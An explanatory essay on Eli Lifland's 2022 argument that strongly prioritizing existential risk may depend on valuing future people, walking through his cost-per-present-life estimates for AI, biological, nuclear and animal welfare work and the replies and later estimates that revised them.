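# Eli Lifland's argument that prioritizing existential risk may require caring about future people

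## What did Lifland claim, and whom was he answering?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and calculation, where their money or working time would do the most good. They disagree about the answer. Many give to global health charities, and their usual benchmark comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which estimated in 2022 that saving a life cost roughly $4,500. Others try to improve the lives of farmed animals. A third group works on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They worry most about a takeover by advanced AI and an engineered pandemic. They distinguish these from global catastrophic risks, such as a full-scale nuclear war, which could kill a large share of humanity but would probably leave civilization able to recover.

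The traditional case for prioritizing existential risk is based on concern for people who do not exist yet. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and extinction would prevent all of those lives as well as kill the present eight billion people. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. A neartermist sets priorities by their effects on people and animals alive now or soon.

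In 2022, several popular posts in the effective altruism movement suggested leaving out the philosophy, because if AI might kill everyone within a few decades, nobody needs a theory about unborn generations to want to prevent it. Eli Lifland was sceptical and tested this argument in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 August 2022.

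Lifland is a forecaster who at the time wrote a blog called Foxy Scout. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He is now a research lead at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind that scenario, and ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he recalled that when he was starting out, he got the most from reviewing other people's work. The August post is that kind of work.

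### The case for leaving future people out

In February 2022, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, made the boldest statement of the view in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. Nanda's argument relied nearly entirely on two probabilities: at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within one's lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance that a biological disaster does. Nanda thought anyone who accepts even one of them has reason enough to consider a career working on that risk. Nanda called these "really weird claims" and thought newcomers were right to doubt them, which was why Nanda cut everything else. Listeners can reject the argument at any extra premise, and moral philosophy adds many.

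Nanda was also a test case, since he did not really identify as a longtermist and gave people in the distant future much less weight than people alive now, yet thought this had basically no important consequences for what he should work on. But he conceded a good deal in one caveat, where he allowed that someone could accept both probabilities and still justifiably think global poverty, factory farming or climate change a bigger problem.

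In April, Alexander, a well-known blogger who later rewrote drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging, approached the question as one of branding. Forecasts at the time gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2052, so unaligned AI (AI without the goals its makers intended) might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought this was a much better opening than a lecture on the moral standing of people in the year 30,000. He then made the stronger claim that longtermism and what he called "thoughtful short-termism" rarely differ in what they recommend, and rarely in ways that affect practice.

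Alexander did construct a case where short-termists and longtermists might choose differently. Suppose someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives in expectation. A short-termist might be indifferent, but a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war, because of everyone who would otherwise never be born. Alexander considered this case unrealistic and admitted that he had included the guaranteed billion to make the calculation work. Lifland's position amounts to saying that rough ties like this one are common once real costs are included.

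The third post, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022), appeared in July. Its pseudonymous author, a 23-year-old man in Britain, estimated his own chances of dying in the next 30 years. He took a published forecast of when AI would reach human level, multiplied it by an estimate that such AI carries a 7.9% risk of existential catastrophe, and compared the result with British mortality tables. He got 3.7% for death from AI and 5.3% for death from natural causes, so if he did die young, there was about a 41% chance that AI would be the reason. The comparison is rough, because the 7.9% figure was an estimate of the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI, which need not mean that everybody dies. The post appealed to readers' concern for themselves, their families and their friends.

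The same argument was still circulating in August, when *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?* (2022) summarized it: avoiding extinction this century is almost all that longtermists want in practice, and more people will accept that goal than longtermism, so advocates should lead with it.

### What was missing

Lifland objected that Nanda's post and the July post both argue that existential risk is large, but don't compare the cost of reducing it with the cost of doing good in other ways.

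If we take Nanda's 1% at face value, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million deaths in expectation, which is an enormous problem. If a billion dollars of safety work removed one hundredth of that risk, it would save 800,000 present lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, and would be considerably more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities. If the same billion removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the price would be $125,000 a life, and the charities would be far more cost-effective. Comparing the two therefore requires an estimate of tractability, or how much a given amount of money or work reduces the problem, as well as the size of the risk. Hardly anyone had tried to estimate tractability for AI risk.

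The July author had partly anticipated this. In his caveats, he asked whether his numbers make AI safety the most important cause for someone who counts only present people. He answered "probably not", since one would also have to consider tractability and cost. But he expected the case to hold for anyone who gave the long-term future modest weight.

Lifland agreed more with Alexander. He accepted that "longtermism" had a branding problem and that the equal worth of future people was probably a poor place to begin. But he disputed the claim that the two outlooks nearly always agree, and in particular Alexander's confidence that $30 million could cut the risk of apocalypse by much more than one in a million. Alexander replied in the comments that his own longtermism, "such as it is", came down to a feeling that extinction would be extra bad even compared with many billions of deaths, a view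 that already goes beyond concern for people alive today.

### The thesis at its actual strength

Lifland claimed only that *strongly* prioritizing existential risk *may* require caring about future people. To test this, he assumed that only people alive today count and estimated the cost per present life saved for several kinds of work. On that assumption, he found that existential risk work is "approximately" as cost-effective as near-term work and work on global catastrophic risks. If future people don't count, the case for strongly prioritizing existential risk depends on claims that are far from obvious about how tractable the risks are and how much animals matter.

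In a footnote added after publication, Lifland explained that by "approximately" he meant within one or two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10 to 100. His own best guesses had AI work saving a present life for a twelfth of what bed nets cost, and he still called the two roughly equal. Someone who simply acts on best guesses would fund AI safety over bed nets, but Lifland declined to because the inputs were so fragile. As he noted, a gap of that size between two solid estimates would matter a great deal, but one revised guess about tractability could eliminate this one. Animal welfare is a stronger rival than bed nets even if his figures are taken at face value, since they put it almost level with AI work.

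Lifland's estimates concern donations, and he pointed out that someone unusually well suited to AI safety research might reasonably choose it anyway. In a Twitter exchange about the post, he agreed that society as a whole should do more about existential risks, with or without longtermism. But he doubted that caring only about present people makes reducing these risks the clear first choice for someone deciding where to donate or what career to pursue.

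Lifland's comparison of existential risks with global catastrophic risks gets less attention than his comparison with bed nets, but it may be where future people matter most. In the same Twitter discussion, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said that a worst-case nuclear war might kill one or two billion people, while extinction would kill all eight billion. For someone who counts only the living, extinction is therefore four to eight times as bad. That large difference could be offset if nuclear war were somewhat more likely or easier to prevent. Counting the people who would have lived afterwards makes extinction worse by a factor with no obvious upper limit.

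### Why the agreement looked suspicious

Before he did any calculations, Lifland already had a reason for doubt, which he called "suspicious convergence". People who value future generations as much as the present one conclude that they should work on existential risk, and people who give future generations no value are told to do the same. Yet counting future people multiplies the stakes of extinction many times over and does comparatively little for the case for bed nets. It would be quite a coincidence if such a large change left the same cause at the top of the ranking. More likely, people reached the conclusion through one argument and then found another argument for it appealing.

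This is only a reason to check. Alexander and Nanda attributed the coincidence to the danger being both near and large. If reducing it were also cheap, the convergence would be real. Checking this requires estimates of tractability, which are missing.

In a footnote, Lifland raised a second worry about the present-people-only view. He asked why someone who doesn't care about future people should care equally about people who are far away. He drew on Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which argues against the theory that each person should pursue only their own interests. Under that theory, people should favour themselves over everyone else but shouldn't favour one time in their life over another. Parfit argued that it is unstable to be partial in one way and impartial in the other. Lifland saw a similar instability in the neartermist who donates bed nets, giving full weight to a stranger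 on another continent but none to a stranger in the next century. One possible reply is that the distant stranger exists and can lose something, while a person who is never born can't be deprived of anything. Philosophers who hold "person-affecting" views, of which the present-people-only view is the strictest, rely on that difference, but Lifland doesn't address it in the footnote.

Lifland was more critical of the appeal to self and family. He argued that people who cared only about themselves and their families would very likely do best to enjoy the time they have, which is unlikely to involve years of hard work on AI alignment. The July author had conceded something similar, that his 3.7% figure probably couldn't justify the work on selfish grounds because one person's effect on the risk is tiny. Lifland granted that fear for one's family might still be a useful motive, but he was wary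 of getting people to act on unsound reasons.

### Two meanings of "longtermism"

Some of the disagreement was about the word "longtermism". Lifland distinguished two meanings that people hear in it. One is a focus on influencing events far in the future, which brings to mind convoluted schemes for changing what happens a century from now. The other is a focus on the long-run effects of events that may be close. Longtermists mostly mean the second. For example, an AI takeover might be ten or twenty years away, and they care about it so much because of everything it would cut short.

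AI risk fits only this second meaning. Longtermists say that climate effects a hundred years out deserve less attention because human-level AI is coming soon, which is not what the label suggests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in the Twitter discussion that the branding confused him, since most longtermists seemed to think the danger from AI was very near. The slogan "AI safety is not longtermist" comes from the same confusion. It is true if longtermism is about distant events, but if longtermism is about distant consequences, anyone using the slogan assumes what Lifland was questioning, that AI safety would still come first with those consequences left out.

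### An earlier objection, and Lifland's own view

Lifland was not the first to object. By mid-June a forum user called antimonyanthony had posted *No, longtermism is not redundant* (2022), which makes much the same point about cost-effectiveness. Even if extinction is likely and terrible, it argues, someone still has to show that the marginal (next) dollar or hour spent on AI alignment does as much good for present beings as one spent on GiveWell's charities or campaigns against factory farming. Antimonyanthony had seen no convincing estimate of that, and Lifland's main addition was to attempt one.

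Lifland only relayed another of Antimonyanthony's points, that some longtermists are "downside-focused", meaning they prioritize preventing suffering, above all vast suffering in the far future. Such disasters seem highly unlikely to strike anyone now alive. For these longtermists, protecting the present and protecting the future therefore don't overlap, and an argument built on near-term extinction gives them no reason to do the work they think matters most. Efforts to shape the values of future societies are in a similar position, since many of the people they would benefit have not been born.

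Lifland himself cared about future people and took AI risk seriously. Two and a half weeks after the August post, he reviewed MacAskill's new book on longtermism in *My take on What We Owe The Future* (Lifland, 2022) and wrote that he strongly agreed "that future people matter morally and we should act based on this". He disagreed with MacAskill about priorities, putting the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 35%, compared with MacAskill's estimate of around 3%.

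## How did he calculate the cost of saving a present life?

Lifland priced every catastrophe with the same formula:

cost per present life saved = money / (people alive who would die × probability of the event × share of the risk removed)

For AI, a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If $3 billion removes 1% of that risk, it saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $375 each. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives six such prices, which Lifland offered as a quick first pass for others to improve:

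| Kind of work | Cost per present life saved | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | $100M to $1B / (8B × 0.01%) |
| AI | $375 | $3B / (8B × 10% × 1%) |
| Animal welfare | $450 | $4,500 / 10 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | $250B / (8B × 3% × 1%), then cut about a hundredfold |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25B / (5B × 40% × 1%) |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |

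At face value, existential risk work saves present lives roughly 4 to 36 times as cost-effectively as global health work. Lifland's thesis therefore depends on his arguments about animal welfare, nuclear war and how fragile the inputs are.

### The 1% behind the AI figure

The 10% comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours settled on the same figure in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), while noting that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%. At 0.5%, Lifland's formula gives $7,500 a life, so AI work saves fewer lives per dollar than bed nets. At 50% it gives $75. Multiplying by 8 billion also assumes that an AI catastrophe kills everyone, although Ord's figure includes outcomes that people might survive.

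The 1% reduction has much less support than the probability, which many people have at least tried to estimate. Lifland took it from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He wasn't sure how long the spending would have to last, so he picked 30 years, for the total of $3 billion. Ten years would have given a cost of $125 a life, and a century $1,250.

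He also wasn't sure whether the 1% reduction in risk was relative or absolute. He read it as relative, so that a 10% risk falls to 9.9%. If it meant a percentage point, from 10% to 9%, the same money would save 80 million lives at $37.50 each. The relative reading is probably right. In a 2017 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would reduce "the size of the existing risk" by around 1%, and put the total risk of a serious catastrophe at between 1% and 10%. If Wiblin had meant a percentage point, a single doubling would eliminate a 1% risk entirely.

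In 2017, the field spent about $10 million a year, so doubling the effort would have cost another $10 million a year. By 2020 it was spending around $50 million, according to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, so doubling it would have cost five times as much. The cost of doubling is hard to use for a 30-year plan because it changes so quickly.

At $4,500 a life, GiveWell's charities would save about 667,000 people with $3 billion. That is roughly 0.08% of the 800 million expected deaths, so bed nets would save more people if spending the $3 billion on existential risk removed less than 0.08% of the risk, instead of 1%. It is hard to see what evidence anyone could have used in 2022 to tell whether the money would remove 1% of the risk or 0.08%.

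Lifland said he was, if anything, more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours. He had seen far more optimistic estimates from people he respected in the field, but he was somewhat skeptical of them because believing that your work matters helps you keep doing it, and people who think AI risk is tractable are more likely to work on it. He also thought the cost varied a lot within the field. He thought funding the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, seemed like a "slam dunk" and much better than the last dollar anyone would spend on AI risk, though he allowed that some near-term work might offer similarly exceptional opportunities.

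### Biological risk, and a mismatch with nuclear war

The biological figure starts from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which priced a general improvement in health care. The World Bank had estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this to a century of protection, at about $250 billion. They assumed this protection would cut the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to get past medical defences.

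Their formula has the same structure as Lifland's, but it counts years of life. Their main results also include future generations, with 10 billion people alive at any time for 1.6 million years. Lifland removed the future people and used Ord's estimate of a 3% risk this century:

$250B / (8B × 3% × 1%) = $104,167 per life

That is 23 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had called the 1% conservative, so Lifland supposed the true cost might be one or two orders of magnitude lower, about $1,000 to $10,000. He chose $1,000, partly because work against the worst pandemics should also prevent deaths in smaller, more likely ones.

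These are decent reasons to lower the cost estimate, and according to the paper, cheaper ways of reducing extinction risk probably exist. But these reasons don't establish whether to divide the estimate by 10 or by 100, and if we divide by 10, biological risk work costs more per present life saved than bed nets do.

The 3% matters just as much. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the danger in three ways. An informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, close to Ord's number. They also built one model from the risk of laboratory accidents and misuse, and another from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. Both models put the risk of extinction at about 0.014% per century or less. If Lifland's formula uses 0.014%, saving a life costs more than $200,000 even after the hundredfold cut. They warned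 that both models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced bioweapons easier to build. Still, when they discounted benefits to later generations, ordinary health care was the better purchase under both models.

Lifland put the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 40%, from an 80,000 Hours range of 10% to 85%. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had estimated that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people on average, usually without ending civilization for good. Lifland knew of no estimate of how much money reduces the risk, so he assumed "the same tractability as biorisk", which he gave as $25 billion for each 1% reduction in the risk. Each such reduction would save an expected 20 million lives, at $1,250 per life.

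But $25 billion isn't the figure behind his $1,000 for biological risk. The paper's price was $250 billion for 1%, and dividing it by 100 leaves $2.5 billion. Lifland's two estimates therefore differ by a factor of ten in the one input he meant to keep the same. He doesn't work out what happens when they match, but the sums are short:

| Cost of removing 1% of either risk | Biological risk | Nuclear war |
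|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | about $1,040 per life | $125 per life |
| $25 billion | about $10,400 per life | $1,250 per life |

Either correction supports his thesis. At $2.5 billion, preventing nuclear war costs a third as much per life saved as AI work, so someone who counts only present people should prioritize a global catastrophic risk over the leading existential one. At $25 billion, work on biological risk costs more than twice as much per life saved as bed nets.

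Nuclear war has such a low cost per life saved because, on Lifland's inputs, it is the largest threat to people now alive. A 40% chance of 5 billion deaths is 2 billion expected deaths, compared with 800 million from AI and 240 million from biological catastrophe. The 2 billion is probably too high, because the 40% appears to cover any nuclear war, while the 5 billion is the toll of a full-scale one. With Buterin's worst case of 1 to 2 billion deaths and Lifland's $25 billion, the cost rises to between $3,125 and $6,250 per life, about the same as saving a life with bed nets.

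### A funding threshold used as an estimate

The range for existential risk in general comes from Linch Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022), which proposed a fund for projects that could reduce existential risk by at least 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion spent. Because this is an absolute reduction, the formula does not require the total risk. A 0.01% chance of saving 8 billion people saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $125 to $1,250 each.

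Joshua TM, a biosecurity grantmaker who posts on the forum as jtm, objected that Lifland had mistaken a funding threshold for an estimate. Zhang had earlier asked how much money effective altruists should be willing to give up for a 0.01% cut in existential risk, and the $100 million was an answer to that question. It doesn't show that any project could achieve the cut for that amount. Joshua TM pointed out that, similarly, a proposal that GiveWell only recommend charities that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that any such charities exist. He also suspected that the willingness to pay already reflected the value of future lives, which would make the range useless for Lifland's test.

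Another commenter replied that the division works without counting future people, since $100 million divided by 800,000 lives is $125 per life. Joshua TM did not dispute the division. He worried that nobody had shown the projects to be available, and that some of them might not save present people at all. For example, a stocked refuge might allow civilization to recover from a pandemic that had killed almost everyone. That would avert an existential catastrophe, but the refuge should not be credited with saving 8 billion present lives.

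Zhang conceded that he had arrived at the threshold by considering how much money longtermists had and how they should spend it, assuming that they would never do better by giving to malaria charities. Some of his favorite projects aimed at recovery, so he thought the numbers deserved a "moderate penalty" for Lifland's purpose. He didn't expect the penalty to be large, because many other people preferred to work on AI risk, where either nearly everybody dies or nearly nobody does. He also thought projects chosen for longtermist reasons could still save present lives more cheaply than bed nets, because GiveWell required a large body of evidence for its charities, while people choosing existential risk projects had accepted almost any amount of uncertainty and weirdness.

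Zhang thought the main question was how much to penalize an estimate for lack of rigour. GiveWell had put years into its numbers, whereas much of his own intuition "grew out of an afternoon of relatively clear thinking", followed by a few days of lower-quality thinking. Lifland added a footnote accepting a moderate penalty for refuges and similar projects.

Joshua TM seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. About five weeks after Lifland's post, Zhang edited the proposal to call the figures "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". He said that he now saw more reasons to raise the cost estimate than to lower it, and that he worried about other people building on his numbers. He had also said in the comments on *.01% Fund* that he had no model of how effective any existing project was.

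Another problem with Lifland's use of the proposal is that its range gives the cost if projects succeed, while his formula requires an average over success and failure. Zhang wanted projects that would reach the target "assuming everything goes well". If one project in ten goes well and the rest achieve nothing, the cost per present life rises to between $1,250 and $12,500, and most of that range is above the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

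### How much does a chicken count?

Lifland based his animal welfare figure on a forum post's estimate that such work does about ten times as much good per dollar as global health work. He divided $4,500 by 10 to get the cost of a "human life-equivalent", warning that the result was especially rough and "very sensitive to moral weights between species". A moral weight is the importance of an animal's welfare relative to a human's, which is needed to compare keeping a hen out of a cage with protecting a child from malaria.

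According to one commenter, the estimate assumed that an animal's moral weight is proportional to its number of neurons, which gives a chicken very little. Shriver gives some reasons for this approach in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*. Researchers can in principle measure neurons, the counts correlate to some extent with mental abilities that might matter morally, and using them is better than ignoring animals. But the commenter considered it about the most pessimistic assumption anyone could plausibly make. He argued that chickens respond to suffering on factory farms in much the way humans would, so perhaps their suffering matters about as much. If so, work against factory farming could be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as existential risk work for someone who ignores future people.

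Some later estimates also favour chickens. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, addressed to the large funder Open Philanthropy, used moral weights from the research group Rethink Priorities. It estimated that campaigns to get hens out of cages are about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities on average, or 100 times if the next dollar does only a tenth as much as the average one. In Lifland's terms, that is $4.50 or $45 per human life-equivalent, against $375 for AI. So anyone who accepts these weights and counts only the present should fund chicken campaigns, and would need a much more optimistic view of AI safety to favour AI instead. Giving chickens no weight removes the strongest alternative to AI from Lifland's comparison.

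Extinction would also end factory farming. One commenter argued that counting this would make existential risk work look dramatically worse to a neartermist, because factory farming makes billions of animals suffer. Alexander raised the same problem as a reason to distrust the whole exercise. He asked whether Lifland had counted the end of all animal suffering and pleasure, and whether doing so might even make extinction good on balance. He thought longtermism was just one more of a dozen such annoying questions. Lifland replied that if the case based on the present could be reversed so easily, that was a reason to mention future people, since the expected value of a long future could outweigh the other considerations.

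However, Lifland's table is inconsistent because it compares present people with future chickens. Another commenter noted that farmed chickens live from 40 days to two years, and that farms don't move existing hens out of their cages after a reform, so the next flock benefits instead. If only beings alive today count, a donation to a cage-free campaign helps almost none of them. The objection about factory farming has the same problem, because most of the suffering that extinction would prevent is that of animals that haven't hatched yet. Lifland's comparison is reasonable for a neartermist who cares about everyone alive now *or soon*, but under the strict view he set out to test, most of the benefit in the animal welfare row doesn't count.

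### Alexander's $30 million

Alexander had considered a trade-off of this kind in April. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. A short-termist should therefore pay no more than $30 million for that chance, while a longtermist might pay far more. But he doubted the case would come up in practice. He argued that nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small, and that anyone with $30 million "could probably do much better than 0.0001%".

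Lifland answered that paying $30 million for a 0.0001% reduction is equivalent to paying $3 billion for 0.01%. The top of Zhang's range was $1 billion for 0.01%, a third of that. These estimates are uncertain by well over a factor of three, so Lifland didn't see how Alexander could be confident of doing much better.

He also rejected the point about small probabilities. People often take actions that have tiny effects on existential risk, whether or not they can measure those effects. A day's work by an average AI safety researcher presumably changes the risk by 0.0001% or much less, and someone still has to decide whether that work is worth funding.

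Lifland's own AI estimate is more favorable to Alexander's claim. If $3 billion cuts the risk from 10% to 9.9%, then $30 million cuts it by 0.001 percentage points, ten times what Alexander's example requires. Lifland's best guess is therefore also that $30 million could do much better than 0.0001%, but he didn't think a guess of that quality could justify the word "probably".

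## Do the replies and later estimates change the result?

Lifland's 2022 estimates put the cost of saving a present life at $375 through AI work and $4,500 through global health work. Many people who replied agreed with his conclusion but thought he had underestimated the cost of existential risk work.

### Diminishing returns

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that Lifland had left out diminishing returns. Todd guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk does a great deal of good. But he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions, and maybe hundreds, over the next few decades. He thought a new donation on top of that would probably do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion, so someone who counts only present people could easily prefer bed nets.

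In a newsletter the previous autumn, Todd had estimated that anyone who could cut existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do. This implies that the charities save a life for about $3,000. At Lifland's figure of $4,500, the break-even price is $360 billion. Todd thought it might be possible to remove a point for $10 billion, which would be about 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. But the next point might cost $100 billion or more, which would be less than twice as cost-effective as the charities.

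His best guess was that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then achieves as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, so a dollar given after the first $100 billion does a hundredth as much as one given after the first billion. Multiplying Lifland's AI figure of $375 per life by Todd's penalty of 10 to 100 gives $3,750 to $37,500 per life. This somewhat overstates the cost, since the $375 was already an average over $3 billion of spending.

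Lifland wasn't sure that the early money had been well spent. AI safety had no settled methods in 2022, so there weren't necessarily any easy wins to fund first. He also thought it unclear whether past efforts, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm. Todd allowed that returns might even increase over the first $100 million. But Scott Alexander pointed out that charities funding long-term work already reported trouble finding new things to fund.

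Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, made a simpler objection on Twitter. He thought that, given the available funding opportunities, AI risk was substantially less tractable than the old 80,000 Hours estimate Lifland had used, so donors might need to value future people for AI work to beat bed nets. He didn't give a number, but if AI risk were 12 times less tractable than that estimate, AI work would lose its advantage over bed nets. I take his view more seriously than most of the guesses in the debate because his job was to look for such opportunities.

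### Ageing, and an earlier estimate

Another commenter noticed that Lifland multiplied a risk spread over a century by all eight billion people alive in 2022. Most of them will die of something else before the century ends, and the survivors will be old, with fewer years to lose. If only people alive today matter, the calculation can't replace them with people born later.

The size of this correction depends on when the catastrophe comes. Suppose each person alive today has a one in 40 chance of dying each year. If the danger is equally likely to strike at any time in the next hundred years, on average about 37% of today's people will be alive when it does, and Lifland's $375 rises to about $1,000. If all the danger falls in the next ten years, about 88% will be alive and the correction hardly matters. So if AI is close, the correction weakens the case for work on AI less than the case for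 work on distant risks.

Gregory Lewis raised this problem four years before Lifland's post, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), and his estimate was much less favorable. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, which spending $1 billion a year would cut to 0.99%. His model gave a range of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. At 32.5 years per life, that mean is about $300,000 per life saved.

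Lewis's central inputs alone give a cost of about $4,000 per year of life, compared with roughly $12 on Lifland's figures for AI. Nearly all of the gap arises because Lifland put the risk ten times higher and thought $3 billion would achieve the 1% reduction for which Lewis budgeted $100 billion. Lewis called his own numbers conservative, and Todd commented that the risk was higher and much cheaper to reduce. But a commenter who had built a similar model at the Centre for Effective Altruism had got £2 per year of life, and now thought the true figure should be at least 10 to 100 times higher.

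Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk was probably not the most cost-effective option for someone who discounts future people, though it compared well with extra health spending in rich countries. He also noted that some people who see no value in creating new lives still care about whoever will exist anyway. On their view, a bomb set to explode in a thousand years harms its victims, and the replacement of today's population matters much less.

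### What makes existential risk work look better

Work against the worst disasters also prevents smaller ones. Prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, for example, would help against both another COVID and an engineered plague. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds much of effective altruism, made this point about biological risk on Twitter. A commenter on Lewis's post said they wouldn't be surprised if such benefits made existential risk work ten times as valuable.

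In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley cite an estimate that COVID cost the United States $16 trillion. The world has seen about one pandemic that bad per century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year to the United States, more than their proposed pandemic measures would cost. The measures would therefore be worth funding even without counting any reduction in extinction risk.

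This lowers the cost of biosecurity, but it adds little support for prioritizing *existential* risk. Several commenters expected most deaths to come from disasters that leave survivors. If they are right, someone who counts only present people should focus directly on preventing those disasters. One commenter pointed out that the best ways to prevent a catastrophe sometimes differ from the best ways to prevent extinction.

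Short timelines also make bed nets look worse. A child saved from malaria might expect to live another 40 years, but if AI kills everyone in five years, the net has added only five. The value falls eightfold only if the catastrophe is certain. With a 10% chance of it, the child can still expect 36.5 years, so bed nets lose about 9% of their value, and with a 35% chance they lose less than a third.

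### What a government should pay

Shulman had argued since at least 2021 that nobody needs philosophy to justify work on existential risk. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* starts from the fact that US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen. At that price, preventing the death of every American would be worth $1.3 quadrillion, and cutting the chance of it by one percentage point would be worth $13 trillion.

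The paper with Thornley, a philosopher, develops this into a full cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a 17% risk per century, or about 1.85% per decade. They propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion and claim it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

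- With fewer than nine billion people alive, a catastrophe gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. A 0.1-point reduction therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, $646 billion is left.
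- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are alive today.

So the programme passes a cost-benefit test even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. If the reduction is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

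The weakest part of the argument is again the size of the reduction in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible to me, but it's an intuition.

Lifland liked the original argument but thought it set the bar too low for altruists, who he said should compare existential risk work with the best use of money anywhere in the world. On the cautious assumptions, the programme saves an American life for about $2.2 million. That is worthwhile for a government that already pays more per life, but far too much for a donor who could save someone in Nigeria for $4,500. Counting people in other countries raises the expected number of lives saved to five million and lowers the cost to $80,000 each, which is still far more than in Nigeria.

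### $9,000 or $325 a life?

Thornley later took Lifland's side. In 2025, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that existential risk is a top priority with or without longtermism. Thornley replied in the comments that concern for future people is decisive. The more optimistic calculation in his paper with Shulman suggests that saving the life of one person alive today would cost about $9,000. The same money would save about two people from malaria or ease the suffering of 12.6 million shrimp.

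Another commenter called this clearly wrong. The commenter argued that even if reducing existential risk by one percentage point took a new Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, it would save 80 million present lives in expectation. That is $325 per life, far less than for any charity GiveWell recommends.

The two sides agree on almost everything except how much it costs to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Thornley's figure of $9,000 per life matches spending $400 billion to reduce the risk of nine billion deaths by 0.5 percentage points, or $800 billion per point. The table puts the estimates so far on the same scale, assuming that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

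| Estimate | Cost of removing one percentage point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, central inputs | $10 trillion | $125,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5-point reduction | $800 billion | $10,000 |
| Todd, a later point | $100 billion or more | $1,250 or more |
| Lifland, AI | $30 billion | $375 |
| Manhattan Project comparison | $26 billion | $325 |
| Todd, a point at 2021 prices | $10 billion | $125 |

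Bed nets at $4,500 fall in the middle of that range. But neither number in the 2025 exchange is a good estimate for AI safety work. Most of the $400 billion would go on pandemics, and the paper allots AI at most $10 billion. If that $10 billion produced even a tenth of the total risk reduction, the AI work would save lives for about $2,200 each. The Manhattan Project's budget is no evidence of how much the same sum would reduce the risk from AI. The post's author said the risk reduction in Thornley's paper looked "pretty vibes-based", and Thornley conceded that all such calculations have to be a little like that, because there is so little evidence about how much any programme reduces the risk.

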